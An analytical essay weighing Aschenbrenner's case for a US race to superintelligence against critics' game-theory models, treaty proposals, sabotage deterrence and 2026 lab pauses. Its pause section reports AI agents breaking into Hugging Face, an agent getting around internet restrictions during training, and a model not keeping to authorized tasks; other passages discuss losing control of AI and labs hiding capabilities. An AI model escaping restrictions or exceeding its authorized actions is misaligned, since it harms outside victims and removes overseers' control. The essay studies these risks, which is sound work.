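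Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that alignment is easy, a 40% chance that it is too hard to solve even with the longest plausible lead, and a 30% chance that it is in between. If a long lead made alignment succeed in half of the in-between cases, it would raise the chance of success from 30% to 45%. But if the race to build that lead made alignment harder in the other cases, for instance by leaving less time for research before AGI arrived, it could easily cancel that 15-point gain.

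Zvi also objects to handing alignment research to AI, which he considers perhaps the worst possible task to give it because it involves so many complications and ways to fail. People would also be asking for help from a system they had not yet shown to be honest. Aschenbrenner proposes demanding strong guarantees before trusting such research, but judging those guarantees would require people to evaluate work too complex for them, which is the problem he started with.

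Aschenbrenner and Zvi also disagree about how to read unclear test results. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a safety margin is for exactly such cases. Zvi replies that if developers are no more rigorous than the interview suggests, ambiguous evidence almost certainly means they have failed and are about to lose control. He adds that even clear evidence of success should make them worry that they have fooled themselves. This is a serious problem for planning a six-month pause, because a government would need a test for deciding whether to resume as well as the time to pause.

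Even if the test exists and the systems pass it, Zvi thinks people could lose control gradually, because anyone competing with others who have superintelligence would gain by letting their own make more decisions with less supervision. Aschenbrenner told Patel that each political faction should have its own AI. That would protect against a monopoly, but Zvi expects that the factions would hand their affairs over to their AIs unless some rule prevented it. He thinks superintelligence might help people design such a rule.

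A longer lead doesn't help if alignment has no permanent solution. Zvi cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares perpetual alignment to a perpetual motion machine. Zvi doesn't go that far, but he sees some wisdom in the comparison.

### How racing uses up the lead

Aschenbrenner expects that a leader with enough time will use some of it on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how large a lead has to be before that happens. Shulman is now director of research at Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

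Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team that succeeds is worth 1 minus the "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

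Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.25, and enmity is 1. If the leader takes full precautions, its rival can win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.75. The rival would then have almost a 75% chance of success, compared with nothing if it lost. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25. The rival could then tie only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, but it has a 75% chance of causing a disaster.

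The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To apply this to the essays, suppose full precautions would take six months. With a two-year lead, the leader can take all of them. With a two-month lead and an enmity of 1, it takes a third of them and runs a 67% risk of disaster. An enmity of 0.5 would lower that risk to 33%. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead is much safer than a short one, but it also implies that reducing enmity makes a short lead safer.

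The model also gives some support to merging the American laboratories, since Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams usually mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model with a similar result. In that model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts more of those resources toward speed.

But a merger that frightened China could undo the benefit. Suppose that teams' capabilities are random and differ by no more than full precautions would set a team back. The formula of Armstrong and colleagues then gives an average disaster risk of 67% for five teams with an enmity of 0.5. Cutting the number to two, one American and one Chinese, lowers the risk to 42%. If the merger also doubled the enmity to 1, the risk would return to 67%.

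Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a rule that the winner must give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gave away half, and the teams cared about those causes 40% as much as about a disaster, an enmity of 1 would have the effect of an enmity of 0.625, and the risk in the first example would fall from 75% to 60%. Aschenbrenner would also share the benefits of superintelligence with China, but he would offer this only once American victory was certain. The offer would make the race safer only if Beijing had expected it in advance.

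The teams in these models choose their level of safety once and can't change it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below the firms' maximum. The danger depends on how far the best model is ahead of safety research. In the more cautious pattern of behaviour, a leader still goes past the safe limit by whatever distance maximizes its profit, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up.

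A pause for safety research to catch up can be long, and the danger continues during it because the unsafe model already exists. If safety research moves half as fast as capabilities, a leader that has pushed capabilities three months too far needs to pause for six months. A leader that extends its lead this way might therefore lose much of it to the pause.

Whether firms behave this cautiously depends on the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, the only stable outcome is for both firms to race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. Telling everyone that a race is inevitable could then help cause one. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

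In a 2025 model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the grimmer conclusion that players who fear coming second will race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe would hurt both of them whoever caused it, so it gives neither a reason to wait. Much therefore depends on whether each side can see the other slow down and respond in time.

### Hiding progress

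The Project's secrecy would make any restraint hard to see. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms are less likely to hold back when they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. By contrast, in Armstrong and colleagues' model the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own, because no team then knows that a rival is close behind. But the United States and China would be spying on each other, and each would know enough to be alarmed but not enough to be sure the other had paused.

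Aschenbrenner would keep alignment methods secret too. He told Patel that a method that makes an AI respect the US Constitution could also make one loyal to a dictator. Zvi answers that secrecy gains little on Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. If China can steal American research, it will get the alignment methods anyway, and if it can't, it will probably lose the race. Zvi also thinks that keeping these methods secret would rule out cooperation and lead to an all-out race. If losing control of an American AI would endanger everyone, so would losing control of a Chinese one, so the United States has a self-interested reason to share methods that prevent it.

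Laboratories might start hiding their progress before The Project existed. Anton Leicht, in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, argues that executives who believed the essays would expect the government to take over their work, so they would have good reason not to alarm it. A laboratory could understate what its models can do, or save up computing power and skip a generation, to reach AGI in one jump. Much current safety work depends on testing each model before building a slightly stronger one, so skipping a generation would remove a chance to find a problem.

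Leicht also doubts that the government would start in time. Early AGI would probably seem too harmless to cause panic, and according to the essays, superintelligence could follow within a year. Officials would have to become alarmed after the danger was obvious but before the final sprint, and then set up a large organization in the time left. If they were late, much of the intelligence explosion would already be over, and The Project would start with whatever lead the laboratories had.

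### The pauses of 2026

In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that no laboratory had been very willing to make sacrifices for safety. Two have since made some. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company suspended for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until late August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

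OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company suspended other training of its most capable models and stopped testing them or using them with tools. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

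These decisions are evidence against the claim that nobody in a close race will stop, since OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals and both gave up some time. But two weeks is only a thirteenth of the pause that Aschenbrenner imagines, and the companies were mainly fixing the failures that had let agents escape. Nobody has yet stopped for months to work on aligning the next generation of models.

Anthropic's written policy is closer to Aschenbrenner's view. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that in February the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of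 OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to make slowing down possible. Critics warned that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of the established companies. The executives were asking for all companies to slow down together, which would hurt each of them less than stopping alone.

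A company's pause is weak evidence of what a government project would do. OpenAI's victim, Hugging Face, could complain in public, and it disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The isolated computers that Aschenbrenner wants would make such escapes less likely, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice one. On the other hand, a president in charge of a merged project could stop all the leading American developers at once, which no company can do.

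Donald Trump shows little sign of wanting to use America's lead to make AI safer. In May he refused to sign the first order on reviewing new models, giving the lead over China as his reason. In late September, after the break-ins and Amodei's appeal, he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would let a government slow down, but Trump treats it as a reason not to. The essays contain no rule that would oblige any president to use the lead for safety. Aschenbrenner asks only that the government take the decision to build each new generation as seriously as launching a military operation, which presidents have often done without asking Congress.

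## Bringing in allies and making a deal with China

Aschenbrenner expects a long American lead to give time for safety research, and he thinks it could also lead to a settlement with the rest of the world. Allies, neutral countries and rivals would get different terms, and China would get its offer last.

### The terms for each group

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies build superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret 1943 pact in which Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. He wants to include Britain because of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain. The NATO countries and other democracies would add industrial capacity.

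Aschenbrenner has two models for a wider group of countries, including non-democracies. One is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to share civilian nuclear technology. The other is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

| Group | What the United States would offer | What it would ask for | When |
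|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic allies | Joint development and a say over military use | Researchers, chip-making, industry | From the start |
| Other countries | Peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them | No superintelligence projects of their own, safety commitments, limits on dual-use applications | No fixed date |
| China and other adversaries | Peaceful benefits and non-interference in their affairs | Nonproliferation and safety rules | Once the United States is plainly winning |

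The wartime alliance he uses as a model for the first group did not last. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1947 Britain decided to build its own, which it tested in 1952. An ally that remembered this would want copies of the model weights in its own data centres, and every copy would give spies another target. The Fable order of June 2026 gave allies another reason for suspicion, because it cut off all foreign nationals, including British and Japanese citizens.

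The NPT is an awkward precedent too. Aschenbrenner says American military power ultimately backed the nonproliferation regime, but the United States drafted the treaty with the Soviet Union when each had thousands of warheads. Two rivals that could destroy each other agreed to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. That precedent would fit a world with two superintelligent powers better than the world he wants, which has one.

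Sharing peaceful nuclear technology can also help a country develop weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, the United States could reduce this risk by keeping a model's weights at home and selling access to it on American servers. But it could then cut off any customer, so a cautious government would have reason to keep its own AI project.

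### Why he rejects an earlier treaty

Many people who worry about AI would start by negotiating a safety treaty with China. Aschenbrenner calls this hope "fanciful". He reasons that two governments alarmed enough to sign such a treaty would also understand that economic and military supremacy was at stake. Each would be tempted to cheat, and would fear that the other was cheating already. Arms controllers call this problem breakout, in which a country secretly breaks an agreement and gets far ahead before anyone can respond.

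Aschenbrenner thinks that if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, any AI treaty would be as unstable as a world without nuclear weapons, where the first country to build a few could dominate the rest. He contrasts this with the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals but each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more would have gained little. He adds that arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty, made matters worse because technology was changing fast.

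If both countries stopped AGI development and inspectors took three months to discover a secret programme, the cheating country would gain two and a half years of progress at today's speed, assuming the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner predicts for automated research. That would be frightening but probably not enough to decide a war. If a country must stay ahead for a year or two to win, a three-month head start leaves its rival time to restart. The case against a treaty therefore depends on the claim that a lead of months can be decisive, which is one of the weakest in the essays.

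The case for a treaty has its own weak point, because inspectors might not find the programme. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they would, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They accept that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, because armies and businesses use much the same systems and inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn military secrets. But they expect the largest projects to be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI.

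That is harder to believe now than when they wrote. Companies train their most capable models on the same kind of cluster they use to serve customers, so a satellite photograph can't show what the chips inside are doing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5's performance with perhaps a sixteenth of the computing power, so looking only for the biggest data centers could miss a serious rival.

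### The Baruch Plan

The United States made an offer of the kind Aschenbrenner recommends when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. A country that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

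The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing bombs first and controls later. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch offered more than Aschenbrenner would in one respect, because the United States promised to give up its atomic weapons eventually, whereas under Aschenbrenner's plan it would keep superintelligence. Joseph Stalin refused anyway. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb the year before, and his spies had already given him much of the design.

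Aschenbrenner could reply that the American monopoly of 1946 was never decisive. The United States had only about nine bombs that summer, and Stalin could expect to catch up. Aschenbrenner would wait to make a deal until China could no longer catch up. The distinction is fair, but his plan then depends on a dominance that the United States never reached in the nuclear age, even during its four-year monopoly.

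Gideon Futerman, who criticized the essays shortly after they appeared in 2024, draws a different lesson from the Baruch Plan. He thinks it failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up building one until the balance was restored. He thinks the United States and China could reach a bargain more easily now than later, because neither has superintelligence yet and neither can be sure of winning. On this view, waiting for a clear winner before making a deal, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would recreate the conditions of 1946.

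### Whether the forecast feeds the rivalry

Futerman mainly objects that Aschenbrenner presents the race as a fact when he is helping to start it. He relies on securitization theory, an approach in international relations which holds that people turn an issue into a security threat by persuading others to treat it as one. He points out that nobody expects a country to launch an air raid because smoke from a neighbour's power station kills ten people a year, but an air raid becomes a real possibility if the neighbour fires a missile that kills five. Governments accept secrecy, emergency spending and force in response to security threats, but rarely for other problems.

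Futerman draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten dangers to humanity, including atomic weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that great powers usually failed to deal with such a danger when they treated it as a contest between nations instead of a threat to everyone. They succeeded in some cases, such as the ozone layer. Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner makes this kind of failure more likely with AI, and notes that the essays mention national security 31 times and humanity six times.

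The word count is weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner spends a whole chapter on losing control of AI and repeatedly warns about self-destruction. Futerman is more persuasive about what happens after a race begins. The Manhattan Project continued after American officials learned, late in the war, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States was ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan requires leaders to race hard and then recognize that they are far enough ahead to slow down, and the second step may be very difficult.

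But the rivalry was already under way when he wrote, as the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Futerman also supposed that AGI might be so expensive that only a frightened government would pay for it, in which case calmer language would delay it for years. Companies have since found hundreds of billions of dollars without any such fear. Futerman's argument still applies to The Project, because Congress is unlikely to fund it unless its members see AI as a threat to the nation.

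### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman attack the argument more directly by accepting Aschenbrenner's premises that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They conclude that a government racing to build superintelligence would face three dangers in turn. Its rivals might attack before it finished. If they didn't, it might lose control of its system, because the sudden jump in ability that makes a lead decisive also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. If it kept control, the few people in command could overthrow the democracy they were supposed to defend.

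Racing would still make sense if the alternative were to lose to a rival who raced. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will.

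The answer depends on the score for racing alone. If it were 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner thinks an American victory would be very valuable because he expects the United States to control what it builds and use it well. Katzke and Futerman think the winner would probably end up at war, or controlled by a machine or a dictator. So they disagree with Aschenbrenner much more about the value of winning than about whether China can be trusted.

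Another of their examples is less encouraging for a treaty. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If that government cares only about survival, it will go ahead unless inspections reduce the chance of a Chinese project to less than 10%. The United States should hold back in the first example even if it thinks China will probably cheat, but in this one only if it is more than 90% sure that China won't. Their claim that inspections could be "far from perfect" therefore holds only if racing alone is nearly worthless.

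In the second example, if the American government put the risk of losing control at more than 20%, it would be safer to hold back even without a treaty or inspections. This is roughly the case that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, has made against the race. He thinks people are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finished first would lose along with everyone else. Each government would then have a selfish reason to stop its own companies, just as it stops them from selling unsafe drugs, and could do so without trusting the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

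Tegmark's argument depends less on diplomacy than Katzke and Futerman's, but more on agreement about the science. Aschenbrenner believes alignment is solvable, so he would reject the premise, and the Chinese leadership might too. A government that wrongly thought the risk was small would keep racing, and its rival would have to decide whether to follow.

### The temptation to strike first

If superintelligence would give one country permanent dominance, every other country would have a reason to stop that country before it got there. Aschenbrenner admits this, writing that, at least at first, the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous". In a footnote he explains that other countries will want to disable the leader's computing clusters before its lead becomes permanent. He sees a real chance of a world war.

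Aschenbrenner wants the government to build the data centres on American soil and protect them against sabotage and open attack. The deal he would offer China is also partly meant to avoid a desperate military attempt to stop the Western effort. He thinks Chinese leaders would accept it once they knew they could not win.

The timing is the weak part of this answer. Aschenbrenner would make the offer once an American victory was clear, but China would have the most reason to attack then, and would have to do so before the lead was complete. To choose the deal instead, Chinese leaders would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country they would soon be unable to resist. A future president could break that promise without penalty. China could enforce it only if it kept enough power to punish a breach, perhaps through nuclear forces that the United States could not destroy, and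 the American lead is supposed to take that power away.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid the danger. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no one to race. The United States might hide its progress, which is difficult with sites that large. Or China might think its chances good enough not to risk a war, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time for safety. Security creates a similar problem, because China can keep up with the American project if its spies can get in and has more reason to attack if they can't.

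In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They criticize a Manhattan Project for AI, which they describe as a desert compound that satellites could easily find. They expect China to disable it, and think extreme escalation would usually follow.

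Hendrycks and colleagues call the standoff between states that can sabotage each other's AI projects mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project could first spy on it, then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training so that the finished model performed badly. After that it could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage because they consider a voluntary moratorium "toothless" without verification.

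Their plan conflicts with Aschenbrenner's wish to defend the data centres. They estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. If construction began in 2027, it would probably open after 2030, when he expects superintelligence, and rivals would have years to attack it. They would prefer an agreement not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They would see the protection Aschenbrenner wants as preparation for a bid for dominance, and Beijing probably would too.

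Sabotage may be a poor deterrent, though. A hidden attack that makes a model perform poorly looks much like an ordinary failed experiment, so the developer might fix the run and try again without knowing that anyone had threatened it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, slowed the country's nuclear programme but did not end it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would be left, a dangerously unstable situation. Aschenbrenner's security programme would create that situation if it succeeded.

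History suggests that open attacks on a nuclear power are less likely than either side fears. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. Countries have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but none of those three could retaliate with a nuclear weapon, as the United States could if China attacked it. But no rival has yet believed that it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent for good, so the record may be a poor guide if Aschenbrenner is right about the stakes.

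China could also act outside American territory. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Aschenbrenner notes that China is predicted to be ready to invade it around 2027, about when he expects AGI. He compares the situation to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

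### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments began negotiating about AI before either was plainly winning. They held their first official talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

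Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings, but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

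The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the wording that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The agreement Bessent described extends a statement of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

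The agreements show that the two governments can cooperate on AI while competing over it, but they don't test Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout. Neither side has announced a limit on the models its companies may train, or agreed to let foreign inspectors into a data centre. A promise to keep people involved in military decisions is also nearly impossible to check from outside, because a person can approve a machine's recommendation in a second and the software looks the same whether or not a person is involved.

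The warning channel may be the most useful part. If an American model escaped and broke into Chinese networks, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but only if the American government knew what had happened. In July, OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, both governments could have gone those days without knowing the cause.

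Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Washington tightened its export controls in the days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they expected to meet again in Miami in December and that their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
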